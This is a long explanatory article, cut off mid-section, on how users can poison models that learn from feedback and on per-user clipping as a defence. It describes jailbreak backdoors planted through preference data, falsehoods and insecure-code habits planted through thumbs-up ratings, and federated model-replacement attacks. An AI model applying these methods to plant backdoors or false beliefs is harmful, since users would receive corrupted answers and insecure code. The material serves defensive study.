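# Limiting each user's influence on models that learn from feedback

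## How a model learns from its users, and what one user can change

Most machine-learning models stop changing when their developer releases them, but the developer of an online learner keeps adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its outputs) with data that arrives while people use it. Spam filters and recommendation systems have worked this way for years, and some language models now do too.

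Users help shape a model that learns from their data, and usually this is intended. But anyone who can rate, report or type can also do so to make the model behave as they want, which is called feedback poisoning. Influence caps are a family of defences that limit how much any one source can change the model, either in a single update or over time. A source is whatever the system counts as one contributor, usually an account or a device, and many problems arise because it need not be one person.

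### From a keystroke to a new model

When a user interacts with the model, the system turns the user's reaction into a signal. The company collects signals from many users, trains the model on them, and releases the updated version. The process then repeats with that version's users. Some signals are explicit, such as a thumbs-up or an abuse report. Others are implied, such as when the user accepts a suggestion, keeps the text, or comes back annoyed. Implied signals are far more plentiful because they require no extra effort from the user.

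The company that makes Cursor, an AI code editor, has published fairly detailed descriptions of such a loop, with figures from its own measurements.

The simpler case is Tab, the Cursor model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions, without asking them for separate ratings. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can score an accepted suggestion at 0.75, a rejected one at −0.25, and no suggestion at 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average score for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. That is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%,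 so training for a higher score yields a model that shows suggestions above the threshold and nothing below it. The real scoring rule uses the same idea but is more complicated, partly because it also considers the size of the suggestion.

The training method, policy gradient, lets the model act somewhat randomly and then makes the high-scoring actions more likely. The mathematics holds only for actions that the current version of the model produced, so after every update Cursor has to give users the new version to collect fresh data. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

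By March 2026 the company was doing something similar with Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions with the current checkpoint, the saved version of the model then in use. It distils these into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions. If the checkpoint passes, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new checkpoint several times a day. In a comparison on live users, the company found that the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

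Jackson and colleagues mention no limit on how much of a batch may come from one user, but they say that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches, which incidentally dilute each user's influence. Cursor may well have had a limit and not disclosed it, since companies have reasons to keep such things private. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, and on November 30, 2026 the product became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Engadget's report does not mention the retraining cycle, so the description of it here dates from March 2026.

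The large chatbot providers learn from users too, though probably more slowly. Jain wrote in 2025 that most of them train on fixed datasets or paid raters' work and release a new model every few months. Their data policies also allow them to use users' ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or down, it may still train on that entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has much the same provision for its Claude models, and says the company may keep the rated conversation for up to five years. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a user who has switched off activity saving and then sends feedback also sends up to 24 hours of chats. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*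 lists learning from aggregated thumbs up and down as an example of what its Copilot models can do. These policies only describe what the companies allow themselves to do. The OpenAI and Anthropic pages give no retraining schedule and no figure for how much one rating counts.

Developers usually use such ratings for preference tuning, which trains a language model to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In one common version, the developer first trains a second model to predict an answer's rating, then adjusts the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Another version skips the second model and adjusts the probabilities of the rated answers directly. Ratings can have a wider effect in the first version, because a few odd ones can change the predicted ratings of answers that nobody has rated.

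Anthropic strips the user's ID from feedback before using it, and Google keeps reviewed feedback disconnected from the user's account. This is good for privacy but makes it harder to limit each account's influence, because once the link is gone, a thousand ratings from one account look just like single ratings from a thousand accounts. A company could apply its limits before it removes the ID, or keep a pseudonym that still groups ratings by account. Anthropic's page does not say whether the company does either.

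### One step of training

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies one of the simplest online learners, a model that sorts examples into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. Each example is a list of numbers x with a label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The model is a list of weights w, one for each number in x. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and predicts spam if the total is positive.

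When a labelled example arrives, the learner updates its weights:

w′ = w − η · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on this example, and the gradient is the direction in weight space in which that number rises fastest. Subtracting it moves the weights downhill, towards doing better on this example. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. (Wang and Chaudhuri add a term that keeps the weights small, but it owes nothing to the user.)

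Cursor's update for Tab has the same form, except that it moves the model towards higher reward. Each suggestion contributes its score multiplied by the gradient of its log probability. With the example scores above, accepting a suggestion therefore contributes three times as much to the update as rejecting it would, and in the opposite direction.

Large systems average over a batch of n contributions before they take a step:

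w′ = w − (η/n) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

This formula averages contributions without regard to who sent them. A source's share of the update is the sum of its gradients divided by n, so its influence depends on how many contributions it sends, how long their gradients are, and whether they point the same way. For example, a batch of 10,000 contributions might include one each from 9,500 accounts, with gradients of length 1, and 500 from a single account, with gradients of length 20 that all point in the same direction. The single account adds 500 × 20 / 10,000 = 1 to the average, which is more than the other 9,500 accounts combined could add even if they agreed perfectly (0.95).

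Gradients of length 20 are easy to produce in Wang and Chaudhuri's setting. With the standard logistic loss, the gradient's length is the length of x multiplied by a fraction, which is above one half whenever the model gets the example wrong. A user who can submit an enormous x can therefore produce an enormous gradient. Wang and Chaudhuri assume that the learner first forces each feature to lie between −1 and 1, since outliers could otherwise move the classifier arbitrarily far. A person clicking thumbs up has much less control over the gradient's length, because the company picks the reward scale and computes the gradient itself, but this doesn't limit how many times the person can click.

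Weighting users by how much feedback they give may be reasonable. A programmer who uses the editor ten hours a day gives more feedback than one who opens it on Sundays, and perhaps the model should fit the first one better. But a plain average applies this weighting even if nobody chose it, and it also gives a hostile account more influence when that account submits more feedback.

### What "influence" means

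A source's influence is the difference between the model trained with its contributions and the model trained without them. If D is the data from everyone and D − u is the same data without source u, training yields weights w(D) and w(D − u), and the distance between them, ‖w(D) − w(D − u)‖, is the source's influence on the parameters. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a fair comparison holds these fixed or averages over many runs. Retraining a large model once for every account is impractical, so developers mostly try to prove or argue for an upper bound on influence.

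The comparison also has to run over time, because each update starts from where the last one ended. Wang and Chaudhuri note that altering one example therefore alters every later version of the model. They also distinguish an attacker who cares only about the final model from one who cares about the sum of the effects over all the versions along the way. If a service releases each checkpoint to its users, the second kind of attacker can succeed even if later updates undo the damage.

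In their model, an attacker alters some examples and the rest of the stream stays the same, but in Cursor's live loop, one account can also affect the feedback that other users give. The current model determines which suggestions those users see, and therefore what they can accept or reject. If one account shifts the model slightly, everyone else responds to the shifted model in the next round. Deleting the account's records and retraining on the rest of the log would not remove this part of its influence, because the log would still contain other users' reactions to a model that the account had helped to shape.

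A user's influence on a model's parameters can differ greatly from their influence on its behaviour, which is what users care about. Influence on behaviour can be measured as the difference between the two models in the probability of a particular output for a particular input.

Suppose one feature of the spam filter records whether a message mentions a certain small company, and an attacker moves its weight from −0.1 to +0.1. Only one of perhaps ten thousand parameters has changed, and only by 0.2. Yet otherwise neutral messages that mention the company now all go to the spam folder, while messages that don't mention it get the same scores as before. A backdoor is a change like this, planted on purpose, that appears only on chosen inputs and leaves general performance intact. Conversely, swapping two internal units of a neural network along with all their connections can change the parameters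 a lot without changing any output.

This is a weakness of influence caps, most of which limit updates because those are what the training system has access to. The effect of a given limit on behaviour depends on how sensitive the model is on the inputs in question, and for large networks nobody knows this in general. Tests before release, like Cursor's, check behaviour, but even a broad test suite will miss a change confined to inputs it doesn't contain.

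### Where the defences come from

Researchers developed most of these defences for federated learning, in which the raw data never leaves the user's device. The standard example is a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. The server sends the current model to some of the phones. Each phone takes some training steps on what its owner has typed and sends back only the change in the parameters. The server averages the changes, often giving more weight to phones that report more data, applies the result to the model, and starts another round.

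When phones train a model and send their updates to a server, a hostile phone can send any list of numbers, whether or not training produced it. Researchers call such a contributor a Byzantine source, and they usually assume that it coordinates with others like it. When a company instead trains centrally on logged feedback, a user can choose only what to type and how to rate, and the company computes the gradient. A defence that withstands arbitrary updates should therefore also withstand the narrower set that ratings can produce, although it may discard more honest data than it needs to.

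The central server also has access to far more information. It can read an account's contributions, compare them with the account's history, discard duplicates, and retrain without a suspicious account. A federated server has only the updates, and some systems encrypt even these so that the server can recover only their sum. However, federated learning already produces one update per device per round, so a cap can be applied directly to each one. A central system mixes everyone's contributions in one batch. To cap an account, it has to keep the contributions grouped by account and compute a separate update for each group, which takes extra computation and requires the contributions to still have their account IDs.

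### One attacker, many attackers, none

Suppose a system reduces each of N sources to one update, shrinks any update longer than M to length M, and averages the results. The effect of this cap depends on who is influencing the model.

A single hostile source adds at most M/N to the average, which is a ten-thousandth of M when there are 10,000 sources. The main worries left are small effects that accumulate over many updates (a five-hour cycle allows about 33 a week) and narrow changes like the one to the spam filter.

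If k sources act together, their combined influence can reach kM/N. For 500 of the 10,000 sources, that is 5% of M, all in one direction, while honest updates partly cancel each other out. The sources may be Sybil identities (many accounts controlled by one party) or real people with a common aim, like the users who pushed Microsoft's chatbot Tay into abusive posts in 2016. In both cases, the cap still limits each source, but the attack as a whole can exceed it.

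When all N sources are honest and happen to push the same way, they can move the average by the full M despite the cap. The cap shouldn't prevent this if what they want is good. But sincere feedback can also make a model worse, either because people reward something that harms them or because the system misreads what they meant, as when Composer learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Honest drift is this kind of harmful change without an attacker. The definition of influence is little help in finding it, because the drift remains after removing any one user and retraining.

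## Attacks through user feedback, from Tay to rated language models

The best-known attack on a model that learned from its users is probably the one on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on March 23, 2016 and shut down within a day. It is also one of the less clear cases, because much of what went wrong may not have involved any learning.

### What happened to Tay

Tay posted on Twitter and chatted on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe in the style of an American teenager. Microsoft described it as research into conversation. According to Snopes (2016), Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the more people chatted with Tay, the smarter it would get.

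Within hours Tay was praising Hitler and calling 9/11 an inside job. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. On March 25 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). The BBC's *Tay* reported at the time that he blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also accused some users of coordinating to "abuse Tay's commenting skills". Five days after the apology, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test and had to withdraw it again.

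Neither statement explains how the attack worked. It relied partly on Tay's repeat command. If a user typed "repeat after me" and then some text, Tay would post the text. Walker (2016), writing in Reason the day after the launch, distinguished this command from the ability to learn from conversations, which Tay's developers had also built in.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) pieced together a more detailed timeline from tweets and from threads on 4chan, a message board with a long tradition of trolling. Users there started baiting Tay at about 11 a.m. on the first day. They continued for almost six hours, more or less at random, and got some laughs but no lasting change that the blog could find. At about 4:50 p.m. somebody found the repeat command by chance, and five minutes later another user posted instructions on 4chan. The blog traces the worst of Tay's posts to that command.

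The blog's author first called this poisoning because he thought Tay's language system had absorbed the repeated text and reproduced it in later conversations. He then looked for later posts that reused the planted phrases, found none, and withdrew the claim the same day.

Tay also wrote some offensive posts without the command. In one example from The Verge's report, which the AI Incident Database has preserved, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." Asked whether the Holocaust happened, Tay answered that it was made up, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*.

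Tay may have learned these associations from trolls. But it had also been trained on anonymised public data and comedians' writing before any user talked to it. A program that strings together related words from a large body of text can produce the Gervais sentence without learning it from trolls, which is how the blog's author explains it. The Holocaust answer is harder to explain this way, though earlier messages in that conversation could have prompted it without any change to the model.

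Better evidence of poisoning would be Tay giving a stranger an offensive answer, in a fresh conversation, to a question that a copy of Tay that had not learned from the trolls answered normally. This test compares w(D) with w(D − u), where u is the trolls. Nobody outside Microsoft had the logs or the copy needed to run it.

Despite this, the security literature often classifies Tay as a poisoning attack. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry on Tay, which PromptRiskDB reproduces. According to the entry, users skewed Tay's dataset with the repeat command, and Tay then repeated the language unprompted to innocent users. An earlier version of the entry, mirrored at Hack Liberty, lists Microsoft's blog post as its source, but that post doesn't acknowledge the repeat command, as Exploring Possibility Space complained. A magazine article in the AI Incident Database also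 claims that Tay internalised what the trolls taught it, again using the Ricky Gervais example.

The record supports the claim that a group of users abused Tay and that Microsoft's design let them. Tay plausibly learned something from them as well, but the evidence does not prove that this was a case of feedback poisoning working against a deployed system. The difference matters for defence because limiting what each account contributes to training does not stop users from abusing a command that posts any text they supply, whereas deleting the command does.

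Exploring Possibility Space also quotes the operator of another chatbot, who wrote that his bot "went casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. He checked the logs and blamed one especially vitriolic user. He left the bot running, and the racism mostly faded over the next few months as it talked with other people, though it occasionally returned. This anecdote from an internet comment is weak evidence, but by the operator's account a single user was enough to change the bot's behavior.

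### False reports to Gmail

There is firmer evidence that spammers try to poison spam filters. Bursztein (2018), who worked on defences against abuse at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to shift Gmail's filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". He reported at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

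Google ran the filter and could see the reports arriving, so there is little reason to doubt the attempts happened. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them worked. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations, so an attacker who skewed one component might still have failed to get any messages delivered.

The simple spam filter from the previous section gives a rough idea of how many false reports such an attack needs. With the logistic loss, the length of a gradient is the length of x multiplied by the probability that the filter gives to the opposite of the reported label. Suppose the filter gives an advertisement for pills a 95% probability of being spam. A user who truthfully reports it as spam contributes a gradient of only 0.05 times the length of x, because the filter's prediction is already nearly right. A spammer's account that reports it as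 "not spam" contributes a gradient of 0.95 times the length of x in the opposite direction, which is enough to cancel 19 true reports.

This advantage shrinks as the attack succeeds. When the probability has fallen to 50%, true and false reports weigh the same. If the mix of reports stays constant, the filter settles where the two pushes balance. Call the filter's probability of spam p and the share of false reports q. The balance is

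(1 − q)(1 − p) = qp

which gives p = 1 − q. To get the advertisement below 50%, then, the spammers must supply more than half of the reports on messages like it. That sounds like a lot, and it may be why the attempts on Gmail were so large. But a spammer only needs a majority on his own messages, and presumably few people open their spam folder to confirm that what is in there is spam.

Bursztein's advice is consistent with this arithmetic. He recommends never letting a small group of accounts or internet addresses supply a large fraction of the training data, and he warns especially against giving too much weight to errors that users report. He also recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and holding back any that fails on a curated set of known attacks and normal mail.

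An attacker doesn't always need a majority. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a widely used open-source spam filter, useless. Their attacker sent emails full of ordinary words. The training process correctly labelled these emails as spam, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and began blocking legitimate mail. A more focused version of the attack could block a particular message. This was a laboratory demonstration, but because the attack involved no false labels to outvote, it gives a reason to be wary of any rule that only checks whether labels are honest.

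Users can also use false complaints to attack legitimate content, which Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. In 2017, for example, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking. An app-store ranking may not involve a learned model, but a company that trains a model on abuse reports to recognise abuse has the same problem.

### From labels to ratings

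A spam report labels a message that the spammer wrote. Rating a chatbot's answer seems to give an attacker much less control, because the model wrote the answer and the user can only approve or disapprove. Such ratings would seem able to strengthen or weaken the model's existing habits, but not to teach it a new falsehood.

Early research on poisoning preference tuning avoided this obstacle by assuming a more powerful attacker. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr considered a dishonest annotator, someone the developer pays to compare answers. The annotator writes prompts that contain a secret trigger and marks the harmful answer as better, so that the finished model complies with harmful requests whenever the trigger appears. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner and colleagues let the attacker add whole comparisons to the dataset, including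 the text of both answers. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested various language models against an attacker who can alter the preference data, and found that larger models were not reliably harder to poison. These attacks are a reasonable worry for a developer who hires annotators or downloads public datasets, but an ordinary chatbot user has none of this access.

*LLM Hypnosis*, by researchers at MIT and IBM (2025, revised 2026), removes it. The attacker in this study has a normal account and can type prompts and click thumbs up or down, while the developer controls everything else.

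### Why rating a model's own answers can teach it something false

The attack exploits the great deal of control that users have over what a chatbot writes. Chatbots follow instructions, so a false statement in the instructions can also appear in the answer. This generalizes Tay's repeat command. It is harmless by itself, since only the person who asked for the falsehood sees it. But if that person rates the answer highly and the developer trains on rated conversations, the attacker's sentence enters the training data as an answer that the model gave and a user liked.

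Preference tuning then makes that answer more likely. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and let π₀(y | x) be the same probability for the model before tuning. Two common methods work on the quantity

r(x, y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

which is positive if tuning has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) takes one rated answer at a time and pushes r up for a good rating and down for a bad one. This suits thumbs up and down, since users normally see one answer per question. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two answers to the same prompt, a better and a worse one, and pushes up the difference between their values of r. Both versions of the attack rely on the same gap: r depends on how likely the answer is, and its truth doesn't come into it.

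This directly trains the model to give the false answer after the attacker's prompt, which no other user will ever type. The attack affects other users only if the false answer also becomes more likely after their prompts. There is some reason to expect this, because a neural network doesn't have separate weights for each prompt. Training changes weights that the model also uses to answer ordinary questions about the same subject, so a statement that becomes more likely in one context will often become somewhat more likely in related ones. Only an experiment can show how far this effect extends.

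The attacker also has to avoid prompts that make the false answer almost certain, because training can then barely raise its probability. For a model that chooses between two answers, the log probability of one answer rises with that answer's internal score at a rate of 1 − p, where p is its current probability. That rate is 0.5 when the two answers are equally likely and 0.01 when the model already gives the false one 99% of the time. The researchers therefore used prompts that led the model to give sometimes the false answer and sometimes an ordinary one. The attacker upvotes the false answer whenever it appears and can downvote the ordinary one, so every attempt yields a usable rating.

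The first step, getting models to waver, was easy. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen and Zephyr-7B, gave it in 47% and 68%. The researchers tested only this step on GPT-5 and did not retrain it on the results.

### What the ratings achieved

The standard training set in *LLM Hypnosis* contained 2,000 examples, of which 10% were hostile and the rest were ordinary preference data. The researchers used it to tune Zephyr-7B with KTO, then asked the model questions without the attacker's instructions. Some questions were open-ended, and others were multiple-choice, where the model chose between the false statement and a sound one.

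The researchers tried to plant facts about invented creatures and things, fake financial news, and a habit of writing insecure programs that don't check whether they have connected to the genuine server. They also ran a version in which the attacker could write training examples directly. In that version, the model chose the target falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Preference tuning can therefore change what a model presents as fact, not only its style.

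With ratings alone, the results were much more mixed:

| Planted content and tuning method | Bad option chosen in multiple choice | Bad content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, KTO | 5% before, 51% or 65% after | No effect with up to 2,000 hostile examples in 5,000; 16% with 5,000 in 10,000 |
| Fake financial news, KTO | 34% before, 80.7% after | No effect with up to 2,000 hostile examples in 5,000 |
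| Insecure code, KTO | 53% after | 60% after |
| Invented facts, DPO | About 11% after | 5% after |

The two figures for invented facts come from two versions of the attack. In the version that reached 65%, the attacker's prompt also included the question the researchers would later ask. This probably worked better because it made the training context more similar to the later question.

In the paper's most striking result, the weaker version of the attack used only 200 hostile examples to raise the rate at which the model preferred the falsehood from 5% to 51%. Picking at random between two options would give 50%, so the attack left a model that had reliably rejected the falsehood roughly indifferent. Even at 65%, the model preferred the sound answer about a third of the time. The rate for financial news was higher, at 80.7%, but it started from 34% because small models tend to guess about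 markets.

The invented facts mostly failed to take hold in the open-ended tests, which are closer to how people use chatbots. With training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them hostile, the model still reverted to what it had learned before tuning. The false content appeared only in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, where it showed up in 16% of answers. An attacker who supplies half of all feedback has much more influence than a lone user rating answers. The researchers suggest that still more hostile data would close the gap. That may be true, but one preliminary result of 16% is weak evidence for it.

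Insecure code is a worrying exception. After the standard 200 hostile examples, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The researchers think this is because the model could already write the program both ways, so the ratings only had to make the insecure way more likely. With an invented creature, the model has to learn something new and stop saying that the creature doesn't exist. If the researchers are right, the behaviours most vulnerable to attack are those where a model already produces a bad option, but only some of the time. Programmers may not notice the insecure code, because the program still works.

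The paper describes the effects of DPO as comparable to those of KTO, but its reported figures for DPO are much lower. For multiple choice it gives 11%, which could mean a rate of 11% or a rise of 11 percentage points. Under either reading, DPO is far below the 51% and 65% that KTO produced. In open-ended answers, DPO reached 5%. The DPO runs do suggest that the weakness isn't limited to one training method. The size of the difference matters to a developer choosing between the two, but one set of runs on one model is not enough to call DPO safe.

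These attacks barely changed the models' general ability. After the attack with invented facts, scores on TinyMMLU, a short version of a standard exam for language models, stayed at around 60%. A developer who checked only for a drop in general ability would have released the new model.

### How many hostile ratings it takes

*LLM Hypnosis* claims that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of hostile examples and much less on their share of the data. This is the paper's most important claim for anyone setting a limit on each account. Experiments on poisoned pretraining data at different model sizes, discussed in a later section, point in a similar direction. *LLM Hypnosis* hypothesizes that hostile examples all push the model the same way, while ordinary feedback is about other things and so doesn't counteract them.

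A rough calculation makes this clearer. Suppose training goes through the data once, in batches of a fixed size B. By the batch formula from the previous section, the whole pass moves the weights by η/B times the sum of all the gradients. If k hostile examples each contribute a gradient of length g in the same direction, and the ordinary examples cancel out along that direction, the total movement along it is about

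ηkg/B

The number of ordinary examples has dropped out. More of them means more batches, but none of the additional batches undoes the hostile ones. (The gradients really change as the weights move, so this is only an approximation.)

The result assumes a fixed batch size. Suppose instead that a developer with N examples always takes S steps, making the batches larger as the data grows but leaving η unchanged. Then B = N/S, and the movement is ηSkg/N, which shrinks as ordinary data accumulates. Cursor's large batches provide this kind of dilution. Whether having more users protects a model therefore depends partly on settings that the developer may have chosen for other reasons.

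The attack's success also depends on what other users talk about. The ordinary examples in the experiments came from a public dataset of general preferences, which is unlikely to contain anything about an invented creature. In a real service, honest users may well downvote false statements about a popular subject, much as honest spam reports counteract false ones, but there may be no honest users rating statements about an obscure subject.

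When the researchers mixed the fake financial news with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time, but the two versions of the paper give different numbers of hostile examples for this result. The 2025 version gives about 1,000. The revised version gives a ratio of 1 to 100, which means about 100, and separately reports that 100 hostile examples were enough for a statistically significant effect.

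The tenfold difference matters because one determined person could click through 100 ratings in an afternoon, whereas 1,000 would take patience or several accounts. If a developer accepted at most 20 ratings per account in each round of training, the attacker would need 5 accounts on the revised figure and 50 on the original one. The lower figure is safer to plan for until the discrepancy is resolved. It describes a shift in multiple-choice answers from 34% to 73% in a small model, and isn't a general estimate of how many ratings it takes to change a chatbot's answers.

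The experiments count the hostile examples used in an attack rather than the accounts that submitted them. They don't test a limit on how many examples one user can contribute, so the effect of such a limit has to be inferred from those counts. The abstract's claim that "a single unprivileged user" can change a model for everyone is correct about the access an attacker needs, but the developer determines whether one user could supply enough of the training data.

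### From the laboratory to a deployed model

These results may not carry over to commercial chatbots. The attack requires the developer to train on the attacker's ratings, and companies that reserve the right to do so, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, may use only a small selection. If the attacker's conversations resembled those in the experiments, they would look odd and rather alike, so the selection process might discard them. The model is also likely to be much larger than Zephyr-7B and may be trained further afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test, and say that they contacted major providers about the problem.

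On the other hand, a real attacker could vary the wording, pick an obscure target and repeat the attack over many rounds of training, and the standard experiment covers none of these. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more. An experiment on a larger model, with feedback from real users and every rating tied to an account, would help a lot, but no independent team appears to have published one.

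No developer appears to have confirmed that someone poisoned its deployed language model through ratings. The lack of confirmed cases is limited reassurance, because language models often make mistakes on their own, and a developer could easily take a planted answer for one of them.

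## Clipping each user's contribution to an update

In a plain average, an attacker can gain influence by sending more contributions or longer ones. Per-user clipping, sketched at the end of the first section, caps the length of each user's combined update at M. This limits both methods within a single round of training.

### The procedure and its bound

A round with n users has five steps:

1. Group the round's examples by user.
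2. For each user u, compute one update Δᵤ, the change in the weights that results from training on that user's examples alone.
3. Measure the update's length ‖Δᵤ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and multiply the update by 1/max(1, ‖Δᵤ‖/M).
4. Add up the scaled updates and divide by n.
5. Multiply the result by the server's step size η and add it to the model's weights.

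Suppose M is 3. An update of length 2 gets a factor of 1 in step 3, so it doesn't change. An update of length 12 gets a factor of 1/4, so it shrinks to length 3 and keeps its direction.

After step 3, no update is longer than M. The server then divides by n and multiplies by η, so one user moves the model by at most

ηM/n

If an honest user turns hostile, a hostile update a replaces their honest update h, and the model ends up (η/n)(a − h) away from where it would have been. Neither a nor h is longer than M, so a − h is at most 2M long and the shift is at most 2ηM/n. The shift is this large when both updates have length M and point in opposite directions. With 30 users, M = 3 and η = 1, one user contributes at most 0.1, and turning an honest user hostile moves the model by at most 0.2.

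This argument holds wherever the update came from, so it covers a Byzantine source. It holds only if the honest users' updates stay the same. They do within a round, because those users all start from the same model, but not from one round to the next. A later section deals with how the shifts accumulate.

Without this bound, an attacker can overwrite the model. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) calls this model replacement. The attacker privately trains a backdoored model w\*, subtracts the current model w, and sends n(w\* − w). The server divides by n when it averages the updates, so if η is 1 and the other updates are small, the new model is close to w\*. In the paper's experiments, a single attacker could give the backdoor 100% accuracy in one round. With the numbers above, clipping would confine the attacker to models within 0.1 of the current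 one.

Equal weighting is part of the defence, because a hostile phone can exaggerate how much data it has. If one of 30 phones claims a hundred times as much data as each of the others, weighting by data raises its weight from 1/30 to 100/129, and with M = 3 its maximum contribution rises from 0.1 to about 2.3. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks, weights all phones equally for this reason.

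The server also has to do the clipping itself, since a hostile phone could skip it. This is hard to do when the system encrypts individual updates. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) suggests that each phone could prove cryptographically that its update is short enough, but describes efficient ways of doing this as an area of active research.

### Why the limit has to apply to users

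Clipping is also common in ordinary training code, where it keeps an unusual batch from changing the model too much. That code usually clips the gradient of the whole batch, which leaves each user's share of it unchanged. Other code clips the gradient of each example. If it limits each gradient to length C in a batch of B examples, a user with one example can contribute at most C/B, but a user with a thousand examples can contribute up to 1,000C/B. Clipping each example stops a single extreme input, like the enormous x in Wang and Chaudhuri's classifier, from dominating the batch, but it doesn't stop a user from gaining influence by supplying many examples.

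*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes two remedies for data that a company holds centrally. The company can keep at most k records from each user and still treat examples separately, which limits each user's contribution to kC/B. Or it can follow the procedure above, sampling users instead of examples, averaging the gradients of each user's records, and clipping each average.

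A company could do the same with logged ratings if it still knows which account each rating came from. In the first section's example, one account with 500 long gradients outweighed 9,500 others. With per-user clipping at M = 1, that account's 500 gradients become one update of length 1 among 9,501 updates, which adds about 0.0001 to the average instead of 1.

That also means a programmer who uses an editor all day counts no more than someone who opens it once. A company that dislikes this can add up each account's gradients before clipping, instead of averaging them. Heavy users then have more influence than light ones, until their summed gradients reach the limit M.

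A rough calculation suggests that clipping could weaken the rating attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, where 200 of 2,000 training examples were hostile. Suppose one account submitted all 200, every other example came from a different account, and the developer trains in batches of 64. An average batch contains about six hostile ratings. If M is about the length of an ordinary gradient, clipping reduces their combined weight to that of about one ordinary rating. Over about 31 batches, the attacker gets the weight of about 31 ordinary ratings instead of 200. That is fewer than the 100 hostile examples that were enough for a significant effect in the revised paper. But nobody appears to have run this experiment, and the attacker would gain more influence each time the developer trained on new ratings.

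### The test on handwritten digits

Much of clipping's reputation as a defence against backdoors comes from the experiment by Sun and colleagues. They treated 3,383 people as users, each with about 100 images of their own handwritten digits. In each round, the server picked 30 users, and each trained a small neural network on their own images and sent back an update.

The attacker wanted the model to read 7s as 1s, but only 7s from 30 chosen writers, about 300 images in all. The attacker had several advantages. One hostile user took part in every round, which corresponds to controlling 3.3% of users, or about 112 of the writers. The attacker also knew M. For each hostile update, it trained a backdoored model while repeatedly pulling it back to within M/30 of the current one, then multiplied the difference by 30. The resulting update had exactly the permitted length.

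The attacker's knowledge of the threshold is also why the researchers studied clipping rather than a rule that discards long updates. He will never send an update that exceeds the threshold, so the two rules limit him equally.

The researchers tried bounds of 3, 5 and 10. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the bound rarely affected them. A bound of 5 didn't stop the attack by itself, but it worked much better when the server also added a little random noise to every weight. (The text gives 0.025 as the variance of this noise, while a caption gives it as the standard deviation, which would make the noise much weaker.) Noise presumably helps because only one user per round reinforces the small, precise change to the weights that the backdoor depends on, whereas many users reinforce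 what the model knows about digits.

The attack was also less effective when the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of users, even without clipping. It became harder as the number of chosen writers grew, partly because honest users had correctly labelled examples of those writers' 7s and kept correcting the model.

The evidence comes from one small network on one easy task. Sun and colleagues also doubted that their attack was the best possible under a bound, and suggested that an attacker might do better by designing the worst permissible update directly or by planning over several rounds.

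### Attacks that stay within the bound

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested clipping with noise on a harder problem. Their model predicted the next word in Reddit comments, and the attacker wanted it to complete particular phrases with a chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". A thousand users took part in the training round, and the attacker scaled every hostile update to fit within the clipping bound.

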